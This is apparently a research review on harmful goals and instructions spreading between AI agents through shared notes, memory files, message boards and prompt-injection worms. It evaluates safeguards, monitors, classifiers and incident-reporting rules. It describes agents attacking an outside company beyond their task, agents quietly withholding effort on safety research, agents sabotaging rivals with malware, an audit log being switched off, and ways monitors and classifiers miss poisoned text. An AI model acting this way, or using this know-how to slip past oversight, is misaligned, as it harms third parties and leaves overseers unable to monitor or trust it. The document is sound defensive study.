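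METR's account of how the agents came to use mailboxes shows why such tracing matters. On 9 July, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. More agents then adopted the idea, and METR found one that examined another agent's mailbox and decided to copy it. A count of mailboxes would not have separated the independent inventions from the copies, and METR could do so only because it had the agents' written reasoning.

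There is less evidence that the agents acquired new goals. METR used AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons. Of these agents, 97 were interested in the program that scored the test, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. Most of them probably wanted a passing score before they found the board, which then gave them a new way to pursue it.

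Some agents put the group ahead of their own tasks by running experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the others could learn about the scoring. In another case, an agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns of misalignment behind the incident.

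But OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents when it gave them a tool for doing so. Their willingness to help may have come from this training, and the board may only have given them agents to help. The same training might explain why some agents treated a stranger's message as permission.

The board also helped a mistaken belief persist. Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the test's answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. The board's founder passed this belief to its successor, and other agents posted it too. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this. According to OpenAI, many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of this mistake, days after they had the right answer. But some agents had read the same research paper about the test, so they could have made the mistake independently.

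METR warns that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied, and may have made the group look more coordinated than it was. The messages and the order of events are more reliable evidence than the analysis agents' summaries of why each agent acted.

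### Why the board came back

OpenAI's investigation suggests that the agents rebuilt the board partly because training had made the idea more likely.

OpenAI found that agents in training sometimes came across notes that others had left as a memory aid or a test. The agents who found them inferred that other agents were present and began using the same place to communicate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the experimental model, unauthorised communication stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this probably made a message board a more obvious idea during the test.

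The agents that rebuilt the board had trained while the first board existed. They also built it differently, putting messages in folder names instead of inside files. The new board looks more like the result of a learned habit of seeking out other agents than a copy of the old one. If so, erasing the notes removed the text but left the habit in the weights. Nobody had copied the weights to another machine, but training had changed them, so this is partly a case of text spreading into weights.

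Material the agents left behind could still influence other agents without any training. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found material from the earlier attack in the package store and used it to regain control of the store. That model had different final training, so its shared history with the first model explains the behavior less completely. METR also reports that a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's method for signing messages.

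### Mythos 5 across test runs

A similar channel appeared in the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project. According to Anderson, instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs of the test, and also used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The institute disclosed this in early August, a day before OpenAI's researchers described their own incident at a security conference.

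Anthropic and OpenAI train their models separately, so agents' use of improvised channels isn't peculiar to one company's models. An account created in one run and used in another also shows that something passed between the runs. But an account is a resource, and an agent can use an existing one without adopting anyone's goal.

These instances also had the same weights and similar tasks. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the last stage of the test, Mythos 5 attacked without live contact with other instances. The repositories may have made the real attack easier, but by that point Mythos 5 didn't need encouragement from another agent to continue.

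Anderson considers this coordination less serious than the OpenAI case. Still, the coordination differs from the four incidents in Anthropic's own assessment, where each instance worked alone. The UK test shows that instances of Mythos 5 can use one another's work when they have somewhere to leave it, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

### A refusal in a shared notebook

Things other than misconduct can also spread. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 report in which several Claude agents shared one notebook while working on a safety experiment. Their task was to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned.

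One agent became concerned that it was, in effect, helping data get past safety monitoring. It recognised that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine the existing ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and later agents did the same.

The agents' scores still looked normal because refining old techniques kept producing datasets. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and read the notebook. By then, the refusal had spread to several agents. They had recorded it openly, but the researchers had mostly been watching the scores.

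This incident is closer to Redwood Research's concern than most of the attacks, because nobody planted the idea and it spread through an ordinary working document. It also changed what later agents were trying to do, whereas most of the notes at OpenAI gave agents new ways to reach a goal they already had. The motive was benign, and Anthropic concluded that the incident hadn't breached its existing safeguards. But agents were withholding effort from safety research without telling the people who had assigned it.

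The main doubt is whether the later agents would have objected anyway. They were all Claude agents with the same task. If each had a 90% chance of objecting on its own, five in a row would object 59% of the time without any influence from the notebook. If each had a 20% chance, this would happen about three times in 10,000.

The way these agents objected is some evidence that the first one influenced them. An agent with ethical concerns might refuse the whole task or raise the matter with a researcher, but these agents settled on the same compromise as the first, which they could read about in the notebook. To measure the influence properly, Anthropic would have to give the task to similar agents with that entry removed.

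Refusals had much less effect on OpenAI's message board. Some agents there called the attack unethical and declined to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but most agents on the board still joined in. One possible reason is that stuck agents could find a solution on the board, and refusals did not give them another. In the notebook, the refusal came with an easier way to carry on working. The reasons given for refusing may also have appealed to a model that Anthropic had trained to avoid harm.

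### Public networks

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, should be a good place to look for text that spreads between agents belonging to strangers. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that within a week it had more than 1.5 million registered agents and more than 100,000 messages. It also reports that Moltbook's users had launched a religion with a giant lobster as its figurehead. If agents passed this religion to each other, it would be a case of context-borne spread.

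Nobody can be sure that agents wrote the posts, and a joke by a few people could have looked like a movement among agents. iAfrica quotes Ian Ahl of the security company Permiso, who found that for a time anyone could pose as another agent, because Moltbook had left its credentials exposed. John Hammond of the security company Huntress says the site had no way to verify whether a post came from a person or an AI.

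Even if every post were genuine, the site had only about one message for every 15 registered agents, so most agents had never posted. An agent that only reads can be infected, but it can't infect others through the site. This may partly explain why Papadopoulos and colleagues found no clear chain of infections there. Their search is useful evidence about one network in its early form, but a payload that agents had heavily reworded would be hard to recognise.

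The tests in Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) were planned, but they ran on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents had built up weeks of conversations. Each agent represented a person, and a timer activated it every few minutes. The agents could post in a forum, send private messages and trade with one another. Microsoft's researchers could trace a message from its source because they had written it.

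In one test, the researchers used a single message, framed as a game, to ask one agent to reveal private data about its user's wallet and forward the instructions to someone else. All six agents in the test group complied, and each chose the next recipient. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

Six agents sent out the same private data and forwarded the same instructions, which is strong evidence of spread because no shared task would have led them to do so. But six agents are a small group, and they ran on models ranging from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class, some of them old by the time of the test. The spread also depended largely on the message telling its readers to forward it.

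In another test at Microsoft, researchers got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few others to support it. The post attracted 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence against the target. The agent that posted the rumour wrote 108 of the comments, so the number of comments can overstate how many agents have taken up an idea. In *Mind Viruses*, harmful messages often became milder as agents reworded them, but here the accusation became worse, possibly because agents could add to a rumour without doing anything they would recognise as harmful.

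### Shared instructions and human carriers

Grok's "MechaHitler" posts in July 2025 are harder to classify. xAI blamed a change to the instructions around the model, which was live for about 16 hours and made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Since the change applied to every instance at once, the behavior came mainly from a shared cause rather than spread between instances. But instances could also read public posts about MechaHitler, including Grok's own, and this may have made the name more common. The posts alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

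In 2025, Adele Lopez described chatbot personas that users copied from one model to another by pasting in prompts. If a persona reappears on another company's model, the first model's weights and system prompt can't be the whole explanation. But models trained on similar writing may produce similar characters when given a vague, mystical prompt, so the prompt may determine less of the persona than it seems to.

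Users decided what to copy and where to paste it, and they could repair a persona that came out wrong, so the text didn't have to survive repeated rewording by agents. It did have to appeal to people as well as models. The companies' controls on messages between agents wouldn't have affected users who copied and pasted it.

### A prompt that reached thousands of computers indirectly

Criminals have already used text to steer coding agents. Krebs on Security describes a January 2026 attack through Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers used a Claude agent to sort bug reports. An attacker submitted a report with an instruction for the agent in its title, then exploited other weaknesses to get malicious software into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

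The attack began with a prompt injection, which affected only the agent that read the report. The update system then sent thousands of computers a harness that could run an agent, as it would have sent any malicious program. It did not send them a copy of the attacker's prompt or a model's weights.

The Cline attack is therefore a confirmed real-world case of prompt injection, but not of a prompt that spread by copying itself from agent to agent. The Moltbook posts aren't a confirmed case of this either, and Microsoft's self-copying message circulated only in a test. The notes at OpenAI did spread among agents that nobody had told to communicate, but they spread mostly because they were useful to other agents.

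## Which safeguards miss harm that spreads through text

Protecting a model's weights doesn't stop a harmful instruction from spreading as text, but other safeguards might.

### A note about the audit log

Suppose a company runs 200 coding agents on 40 projects. One agent's long job keeps failing because the audit log, which records every command the agents run, fills the disk. The agent switches the log off and finishes the job. It then adds a note of about 400 bytes to the shared project file, advising other agents to switch the log off before long jobs and to add the same advice to any other project with this problem. An employee approves the note along with a dozen other changes because it looks like routine maintenance advice.

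From then on, the harness puts the note into the context of every agent that opens the project. Some agents follow it, and a few copy it into other projects. After a month, 30 of the 40 projects have the note, and many of the company's agents leave no record of what they do. When one of them deletes a customer's data, nobody can find out why.

These agents were only trying to finish their work. But an agent planning sabotage could have written the same note to get the log out of the way, so a reader couldn't tell from the wording which kind of agent wrote it.

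| Safeguard | What it checks | Likely result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls on weights | Who reads or copies the weights | No alert |
| Limits on outgoing data | How much data leaves the company | No alert, because the note stays inside |
| Self-replication test | Whether a model can obtain machines and install working copies | A score that has no bearing on the note |
| Alignment test before release | How the model behaves in test situations, usually without months of notes | Good behaviour, with the log left on |
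| Safety classifier | Whether a text resembles known kinds of harmful content | Probably a pass |
| Monitor that reads one agent's record | Whether that agent did something suspicious | An agent following its project's instructions |
| Continuation evaluation | How a model behaves after reading what another instance left behind | Possibly a failure, if the testers include a note like this one |

### Weight controls and containment

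Anthropic's limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop the note, because the note never leaves the company. Even if it did, it would have to be sent five billion times to send as much data as a two-terabyte weights file. Rules on who can read the weights don't help either, since the agents only have to edit a text file, which is part of their job.

Ordinary software security has a better chance of stopping the note. Redwood Research mentions sandboxes, which confine an agent to part of a system, and pull requests, which let a colleague review a change before it takes effect. Redwood expects models to get around these measures more often as they get better at finding exploits. But the note can spread without an exploit, because it looks sensible enough to pass review and agents with permission to work on two projects carry it from one to the other.

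OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI trains these models without internet access and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

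These measures would prevent some kinds of spread. Instances of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories, which they couldn't have reached without internet access. But OpenAI's agents left their first notes in a package store inside the company, and cutting off the internet doesn't by itself close a channel like that. A stop order also leaves the text in place. If the company in the example stopped all 200 agents and restarted them the next day, the harness would load the note again.

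### Self-replication tests

Passing on the note requires none of the skills that self-replication tests such as RepliBench measure. A model could fail every such test and still edit a text file, so a low score is no evidence that it won't spread instructions.

Text can also affect whether a model tries to copy its weights. In one scenario that Das and colleagues tested, an agent's goal is to copy itself to an outside machine. It can't, so it leaves a note for a later agent that can. When GPT-5.6 Sol played both agents, the second one attempted the copy in one run out of eight. When the weaker GPT-5 Mini played the first agent, Sol attempted it in five out of eight. A replication test could show that Sol can copy itself, but not that another model's notes make it more likely to try.

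Eight runs are too few to measure the difference precisely. But Das and colleagues found 12 combinations of models and scenarios in which a model took the harmful action more often when a different model had left the notes. Often this was because the other model was more likely to write the goal down. A company that tests each of its models only with that model's own notes could therefore underestimate what happens when its models share a memory.

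### Testing a model without its memories

Before releasing a model, developers test it for misbehaviour in many situations. These tests usually start from a fresh context or a short invented history. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared seven earlier benchmarks, most of them for agents. Five had no memory that lasted between sessions, and the other two had it only in part.

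In an experiment by Das and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a bank's fraud desk, where a customer's payment looked suspicious but the file showed that the customer had just moved house. With ordinary instructions throughout, the model never froze the account in eight runs. When an earlier instance with a misaligned prompt had left notes in the memory, the model froze the account in seven of eight runs and added an innocent person to a fraud database shared between banks. A test without those notes would probably have found no problem.

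The model in the audit-log example would do well for the same reason. Nothing in a fresh project would prompt it to switch off the log.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related weakness in the company's pre-release tests. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways those tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access. OpenAI's explanation is that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. Shared notes extend those opportunities, because a behaviour can continue after the run that started it has ended.

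One partial remedy is to test a new model on contexts from real production conversations, as *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes. These contexts contain few clues that the model is being tested, and they are representative of what it will meet after release. Whether testers find a problem then depends mainly on how many conversations they simulate and how well they recognise misbehaviour.

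If those contexts included project files, this method could catch a note that was already common but would probably miss a rare one. The testers would also have to recognise that switching off the log was wrong, even though the project file recommended it.

The method is worse at catching a note that doesn't exist yet. The conversations come from earlier models, so they can't include the notes the new model would write after a month of work. And if the testers simulate each conversation separately, a bad note from one simulation never reaches another.

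Testing several agents together could fill part of this gap, but Anderson found very few such tests in the system cards that companies publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 had some basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The only other example was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

Anderson also describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents shared a codebase, but each had instructions to convert it to a different programming language. The agents often escalated to extreme measures, including sabotaging one another with self-replicating malware. This was a conflict rather than the spread of a goal, but testing any one agent alone would have missed the sabotage because it would have had no rival.

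### Continuation evaluations

Misalignment continuation evaluations may address the gap more directly. Testers place a model partway through misconduct and record whether the model continues, corrects or ignores the misconduct.

Small versions of such tests already exist. In one, testers generate a transcript of an agent misbehaving, cut it off soon after the misconduct becomes visible, and ask the model for the next step. They also check whether the model admits what happened earlier. In another, the model takes over sabotaged safety research in a realistic codebase, and the testers compare its private reasoning with what it reports. Das and colleagues cite work on models that continue sabotage they wouldn't have started themselves, a behavior that an ordinary alignment test would miss.

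The proposal would extend these tests beyond half-finished tasks to cases where the model inherits the problem through a summary of earlier work, a memory file, a shared repository, a message from another agent or a web page. Testers would search for the most persuasive versions, as an attacker would, instead of relying on examples that happen to turn up.

Testers could give a model the project file and a long job, count how often it switches off the audit log, and check whether it copies the note into another project. They could then give the edited files to a new instance and repeat the test. This would show how the advice changes as it passes between agents, and whether agents become less likely to follow it.

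Even a good test of this kind wouldn't predict how far the note would spread in a particular company, because that also depends on how many agents read each file. The company would have to get that number from its own records of which agents open which files.

Wang and colleagues found that a model may also notice that the earlier steps in a transcript aren't its own. A note in a shared file should be less vulnerable to this problem, because a model has no reason to expect that it wrote the file. The model might still recognise the test in other ways, for example if the project looked artificial.

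Continuation tests, like other audits, can't easily reproduce months of accumulated memory, so they are better for finding models that accept bad advice than for predicting what the advice will be.

### Blaming the model for what is in its memory

If the company does notice the missing logs, it might conclude that the model is unreliable and retrain or replace it, but the new model would read the same note. Ahad and colleagues call this mistake the misattribution gap and studied it with documents that an attacker had planted.

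In their experiments, one agent gathered financial or medical data, a second analysed it, and a third wrote a report. All three searched a shared store of documents for the rules they had to follow. The researchers added one document that looked like a compliance policy but led the agents to include customer or patient numbers that the real rules forbade. They tested 70 such documents, each in a store with 90 ordinary ones, and each search returned three documents.

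Five documents had no measurable effect on the main model, gpt-oss-20b, because it already included the forbidden data in its outputs without them. For the other 65, the share of the agents' outputs with forbidden data rose by an average of 69 percentage points. On four other small models, the increase was between 51 and 64 points. In 59 of the 65 cases, the main model's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority, so the model was trying to follow the rules when it included the data.

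The researchers also ran four safety classifiers, which are models that check text for harmful content. The classifiers checked each document when it entered the store and when an agent retrieved it, and then checked the agents' combined output. The paper's abstract reports no detections by any of them, but the detailed results are less extreme:

| Classifier | Flagged on entering the store | Flagged in the final output |
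|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0% | 20% |
| WildGuard | 14% | 30% |
| AprielGuard | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% |

AprielGuard's record is the most worrying, because its developers had trained it specifically to detect poisoned memory. Ahad and colleagues attribute the failures to the documents' official tone. When they rewrote five of the documents as blunt orders, WildGuard blocked four. But AprielGuard and Granite Guardian blocked only one each, so tone can't fully explain their failures. A general classifier may also have no information that a particular company bans customer numbers from its reports.

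A classifier checking the note about the audit log would have the same difficulty, because switching off a log is sometimes reasonable, and whether it is here depends on the company's rules. Tools designed for more obvious attacks may not help much either. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover attacks on memory, and that agents designed to save and retrieve more are easier to exploit.

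Safety classifiers sometimes block harmful text. Das and colleagues could test Claude Fable 5 on only five of their 20 scenarios because its provider's classifiers blocked the rest. Many of those scenarios involved openly harmful goals, though, so this doesn't show that the same classifiers would stop a harmful instruction that reads like a plausible maintenance tip.

Ahad and colleagues then tried to trace 64 of the failures to their cause, using three existing methods that analyse agents' logs. Together, these methods had identified the source of ordinary failures about 54% of the time. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory. The third classified every case as ambiguous but flagged the memory as a possible cause.

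Ahad and colleagues also count the third result as a failure, because they expect a company that gets an ambiguous answer to retrain the model anyway. That seems too pessimistic, since an investigator who received 64 warnings about the memory would have good reason to inspect it.

The theoretical argument is more convincing. A sound model that reads a bad document and a misaligned model that reads only good ones can produce identical logs. Investigators can't tell the two apart by testing or retraining the model if they never examine what it was reading.

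Investigators who still have the memory can remove one document at a time and run the task again. If the problem disappears, they have probably found the cause. This method identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 cases where it could produce a result, and it wrongly flagged no documents in 14 harmless cases. The company in the example could do the same with its project files if it had kept old versions and could reproduce the failure without the missing logs.

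The planted documents also cut the share of safe outputs to about a fifth of its starting level within five sessions, and it stayed there through session 20. But the size of this effect depends heavily on how it is measured. An AI judge found forbidden data in 88% of outputs, while a search for the exact field names found it in only 19%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to the many outputs that conveyed the data without naming the field.

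They didn't test the cycle of retraining that they warn about. But the documents worked on five different models, which suggests that replacing the model often wouldn't solve the problem. Planted memories also exist outside the laboratory. Ahad and colleagues cite a 60-day investigation in which Microsoft's security team found 31 companies in 14 industries trying to plant text in AI assistants' memories.

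A company can also make the opposite mistake of removing the text without checking the model. If a model tends to switch off logs whenever they slow it down, deleting the note won't stop it. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after the company erased the first one, probably because training had made them more likely to build one. A company that finds a bad note therefore has to check both the file and the model.

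### Watching one agent at a time

Many monitoring rules apply to each agent's record separately. In the example, each record shows an agent switching off a log because of a recommendation in its project file, which looks like a minor fault at worst. The serious problem is that agents in 30 projects are doing it, and a monitor that never compares records would miss this.

Attackers have already exploited the same weakness. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm came from the tasks in combination. An unintended goal that spread through notes could produce a similar pattern without anyone planning it.

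A monitoring model that reads the project file may treat the advice about the log as company policy. Without the file, it may be unable to explain the agents' behavior. If it relies on the audit log, it stops receiving information from exactly the agents that have followed the advice.

Redwood Research points out that a developer could deal with harm that spreads through text without designing safeguards specifically for spread. AI control research assumes that the deployed model is actively working against its developer and looks for measures that keep the deployment safe anyway. Such a model is more dangerous than one that picks up a bad goal during deployment, so controls that work against it should also work against the less dangerous model.

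This is a good argument if the controls cover the whole deployment. A developer that expected every agent to be hostile and to cooperate with the others would treat project files as possible messages between them. It would also require independent approval before any agent switched off an audit log, no matter who recommended it. The note would then do little harm, even if every agent believed it.

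But a developer loses this protection wherever it makes an exception. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If controls cover only the most sensitive work, a note could also spread among agents doing other work, and some of those that read it might later move to sensitive work.

### What developers' own reports cover

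When Redwood Research wrote about the spread of misaligned goals in May 2025, it knew of no leading AI company that had mentioned addressing this kind of risk in its safety policies or research. In 2026, Redwood Research compared what five companies had published about particular models:

| Company | Document | Assessment of loss of control | Spread after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report on Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Discussed |
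| Meta | Safety report on Muse Spark | Yes, with an overall judgement | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | System card for GPT-5.5 | No substantive analysis, but relevant evidence | Not discussed |
| Google DeepMind | System card for Gemini 3.1 | No substantive analysis | Not discussed |
| xAI | Model card for Grok 4.1 | No substantive analysis | Not discussed |

Google DeepMind had acknowledged the related problem of "goal drift" in a general paper on AI safety but didn't apply the idea to Gemini 3.1. OpenAI's card included much more evidence, for example about monitoring, than Google's or xAI's.

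A company can have useful protection without describing it in a risk report. OpenAI's monitoring might catch some harmful notes even though the GPT-5.5 card doesn't include an analysis of how they would spread. But outsiders need that analysis to judge whether the monitoring covers the right files and messages. The comparison is also limited to particular models, so it doesn't cover what these companies have done since.

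Anthropic's August report has no separate pathway for spread, so the note in the audit-log example might not fit any of its pathways until an agent took advantage of the missing records.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of misalignment. The long-term aim is a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument for safety like those used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI admits that this will be hard to achieve for AI.

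It makes sense for the documentation to start with training, since that is when OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes. Whether it would catch the next case depends on which questions it covers. Asking which machines a model can reach might not have revealed the message board, because the agents had permission to use the package store. It would have been more useful to ask what one run can leave behind for another.

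### Which incidents developers have to report

The definition of a serious incident can vary even within one company. OpenAI notes that two of its frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act, while the older *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's own approach to severe risks.

California's SB 53, as the governor signed it in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report four kinds of incident:

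- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of conduct
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

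Only the first kind mentions weights, but spread through context would count under the others only in extreme cases. Deleting one customer's data would normally cause no injury and far less than $1 billion in damage. The last kind is the closest match, since it doesn't require anyone to come to harm and switching off an audit log does weaken monitoring. But the agent in the example switched the log off openly, in a file that an employee approved. If a misaligned agent had invented the disk problem as an excuse, the company might have to report the incident, provided it could recognise the deception and the greater risk.

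New York's legislature passed a broader definition in its RAISE Act in June 2025. It covered the theft, accidental release or escape of weights, and also a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this was clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Harm that spreads through text would fit the second category more easily, because that category doesn't require deception or an injury. The governor signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

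The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets reporting deadlines for different kinds of serious incident. Signatories must make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The code's examples of such a breach include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights, by people or by the model itself. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore qualify because of what the agents did to another company, and the message board would be part of the explanation of the attack. If OpenAI had recognised the board and shut it down before the attack, the board would have been much harder to fit under any of the code's headings.

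Developers can report such cases voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour from the previous six months, a criterion that doesn't require stolen weights or an injury. Das and colleagues cite three OpenAI misalignment reports from that month that concern text. One is about self-replicating prompt injections. In the other two, models wrote unauthorised instructions, including some to hide mistakes, into summaries of their own work that the harness would load when they continued.

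## Which defences work against it, and can the spread be undone?

A payload stops spreading if the agent that reads it refuses to pass it on, if the harness doesn't save it, or if nothing loads it again. Researchers have tested defences at each point, and a few of them blocked every attack in their tests. Researchers have studied how to clean up after a payload has spread much less.

### A warning in the system prompt

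Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph to the end of the default SOUL.md, which their harness puts in the system prompt. In it, they warned agents that other agents carried ideas or goals that try to spread, and told them to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. They used their first version without tuning it. With the paragraph in place, none of their action payloads spread in the chain of short meetings.

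They next tried to evolve payloads that could get past the warning. Over 15 generations, they tested more than 150 payloads on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the model writing the payloads could read the conversations where earlier versions had failed. No payload spread further than one hop, and most didn't persuade even the first agent. Occasionally an agent carried out the action but refused to pass the payload on.

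Many of the warned agents also "cured" the agent that had tried to infect them by persuading it to rewrite its SOUL.md. One cured agent replaced the payload with advice to be suspicious of its own files and to consult other agents when in doubt. Resistance can therefore spread through the same channel as the payload.

The warning worked because these payloads needed a clear request for copies in order to spread, and a clear request matched the warning. When the request was vague, agents stopped passing the payload on. But the researchers acknowledge that their search was unlikely to find subtle payloads, and that a jailbreak might get a model to ignore its system prompt.

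A warning about copying also gives agents no reason to suspect influence that comes without a request. The numbers in *Thought Virus* carried a bias but no instruction, and Vaid's agents copied a cheat without being asked.

The warning could also interfere with ordinary work, because teams often ask agents to pass things on, for example in handover notes. The test couldn't measure how many useful requests a warned agent would refuse, since agents in the chain had almost nothing legitimate to pass on.

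### Written rules and locked files

Written rules did much less to stop the OpenClaw worm. Zhang and colleagues collected rules that OpenClaw users recommend to each other and tested three increasingly strict sets on four models. Each set included the rules from the one before. The table shows how often the worm succeeded.

| Rules in the agent's files | Web page | Skill | Chat message | All routes |
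|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| Be careful with links and outside actions | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Treat outside text as data, not instructions | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Never change your own files because outside text asks | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

Even the strictest rules failed more than a third of the time. In these failures, the agent usually found the rule and the payload in the same file, gave them equal authority, and followed the payload because it set out concrete steps.

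The two studies used different models and attacks, and the worm had up to 24 conversational turns to persuade each target. The wording may also matter, but neither study tried the other's. None of the rules in the table told agents to refuse requests to pass text on, which was the main point of the other warning.

Zhang and colleagues also tested controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. Restricting which commands an agent could run stopped all of the worm's harmful tasks. But 75% of agents still stored the payload and 70% still passed it on, almost as many as without the restriction.

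OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely. The agent works in a temporary container, so any change to AGENTS.md disappears at the end of the session. But the agent can't keep useful changes to its instructions either. A sandbox also can't discard changes to shared project files without discarding the agent's work, so it wouldn't remove the note about the audit log.

Zha and Wang found a similar trade-off with permissions. On one harness, turning off messaging left the worm in place but unable to spread, and turning off file writing let it spread but not persist. Turning off both stopped it, but the agent could then do little useful work.

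Asking a person to approve risky actions takes time. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then loosened the approval setting. This is one user's complaint, but it may help explain why the researchers found nobody using the strictest controls.

### Tracking where text came from

A filter that looks for suspicious phrases may miss a payload once an agent has summarised it in its own words. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a memory firewall that keeps a record of the source's authority when the agent saves and retrieves the text. A summary of a stranger's email would then have no more authority than the email.

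Zha and Wang combined this idea with restrictions on reading and writing. Their harness labels a file as tainted if it came from an untrusted source, or if an agent wrote it after reading untrusted text. It then applies four rules:

- An agent can't read a tainted file while it has the power to take high-risk actions. An ordinary program can still check the file and return a short result, such as an error code.
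- An agent can't change the files that define its identity and basic rules. Only an administrator can, through a signed update.
- New memories go into a separate store that the harness doesn't load. The harness moves a memory into the trusted store only if it has an approved format, source and scope, limited authority, and an expiry date.
- After reading outside text, an agent can summarise or analyse it, but can't message other agents, run commands or change trusted memory without approval.

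To spread through files, a payload has to reach an agent that can act on it. The first rule keeps such an agent from reading a payload in a tainted file, and the last rule removes the agent's ability to pass on a payload that arrives in a new message. Zha and Wang proved that an attacker's text can't spread this way as long as the harness controls every relevant read and action, the labels are permanent, the initial files are clean, and no model can remove a label.

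The proof doesn't cover a goal that arises in the model's own reasoning. The second and third rules would still help in that case, since they restrict what an agent can save regardless of where the idea came from.

In tests on one of the three harnesses, the system blocked every attack that had worked before. Zha and Wang say that ordinary work continued, but they don't report the number of trials or how much the checks slowed the agents down.

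The defence could be burdensome in an office, where an agent that reads customers' emails all day would need approval for many of its actions, and anything it wrote would be tainted for the next agent. Zha and Wang also accept that the approved formats make memory less expressive. A useful tip written in ordinary sentences might never reach the trusted store.

### Checking memories before saving them

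*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a check that uses fewer resources, in which a commercial classifier scanned each assistant's list of memories for signs of prompt injection. It flagged all 104 infected lists and none of the 104 ordinary ones. It also flagged all 12 infected lists in which another model had paraphrased the instructions.

However, the classifier also flagged all 24 lists that contained harmless instructions, such as a user's rule to confirm the total before ordering. *Share-Borne AI Virus* then asked it whether any instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. False alarms fell to 4 out of 24, and the classifier still caught all 104 infected lists. At that rate, a user whose assistant saved 30 harmless instructions a month would still get about five false alarms a month.

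With the original question, the classifier caught only one of five lists that contained a false belief but no instruction. Such a belief could still affect the assistant that stored it, but the virus needs an instruction to keep spreading. The researchers ran the classifier on saved memories after the outbreaks, and they hadn't designed the payload to evade it. So the test doesn't measure how far a virus would spread with the classifier in place, or how well the classifier would work against an attacker who knew about it.

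Developers can also train models to resist malicious text. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks, and used it to train GPT-5.6 Sol. This helped cut failures to a sixth on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, where the attack is in the user's own message.

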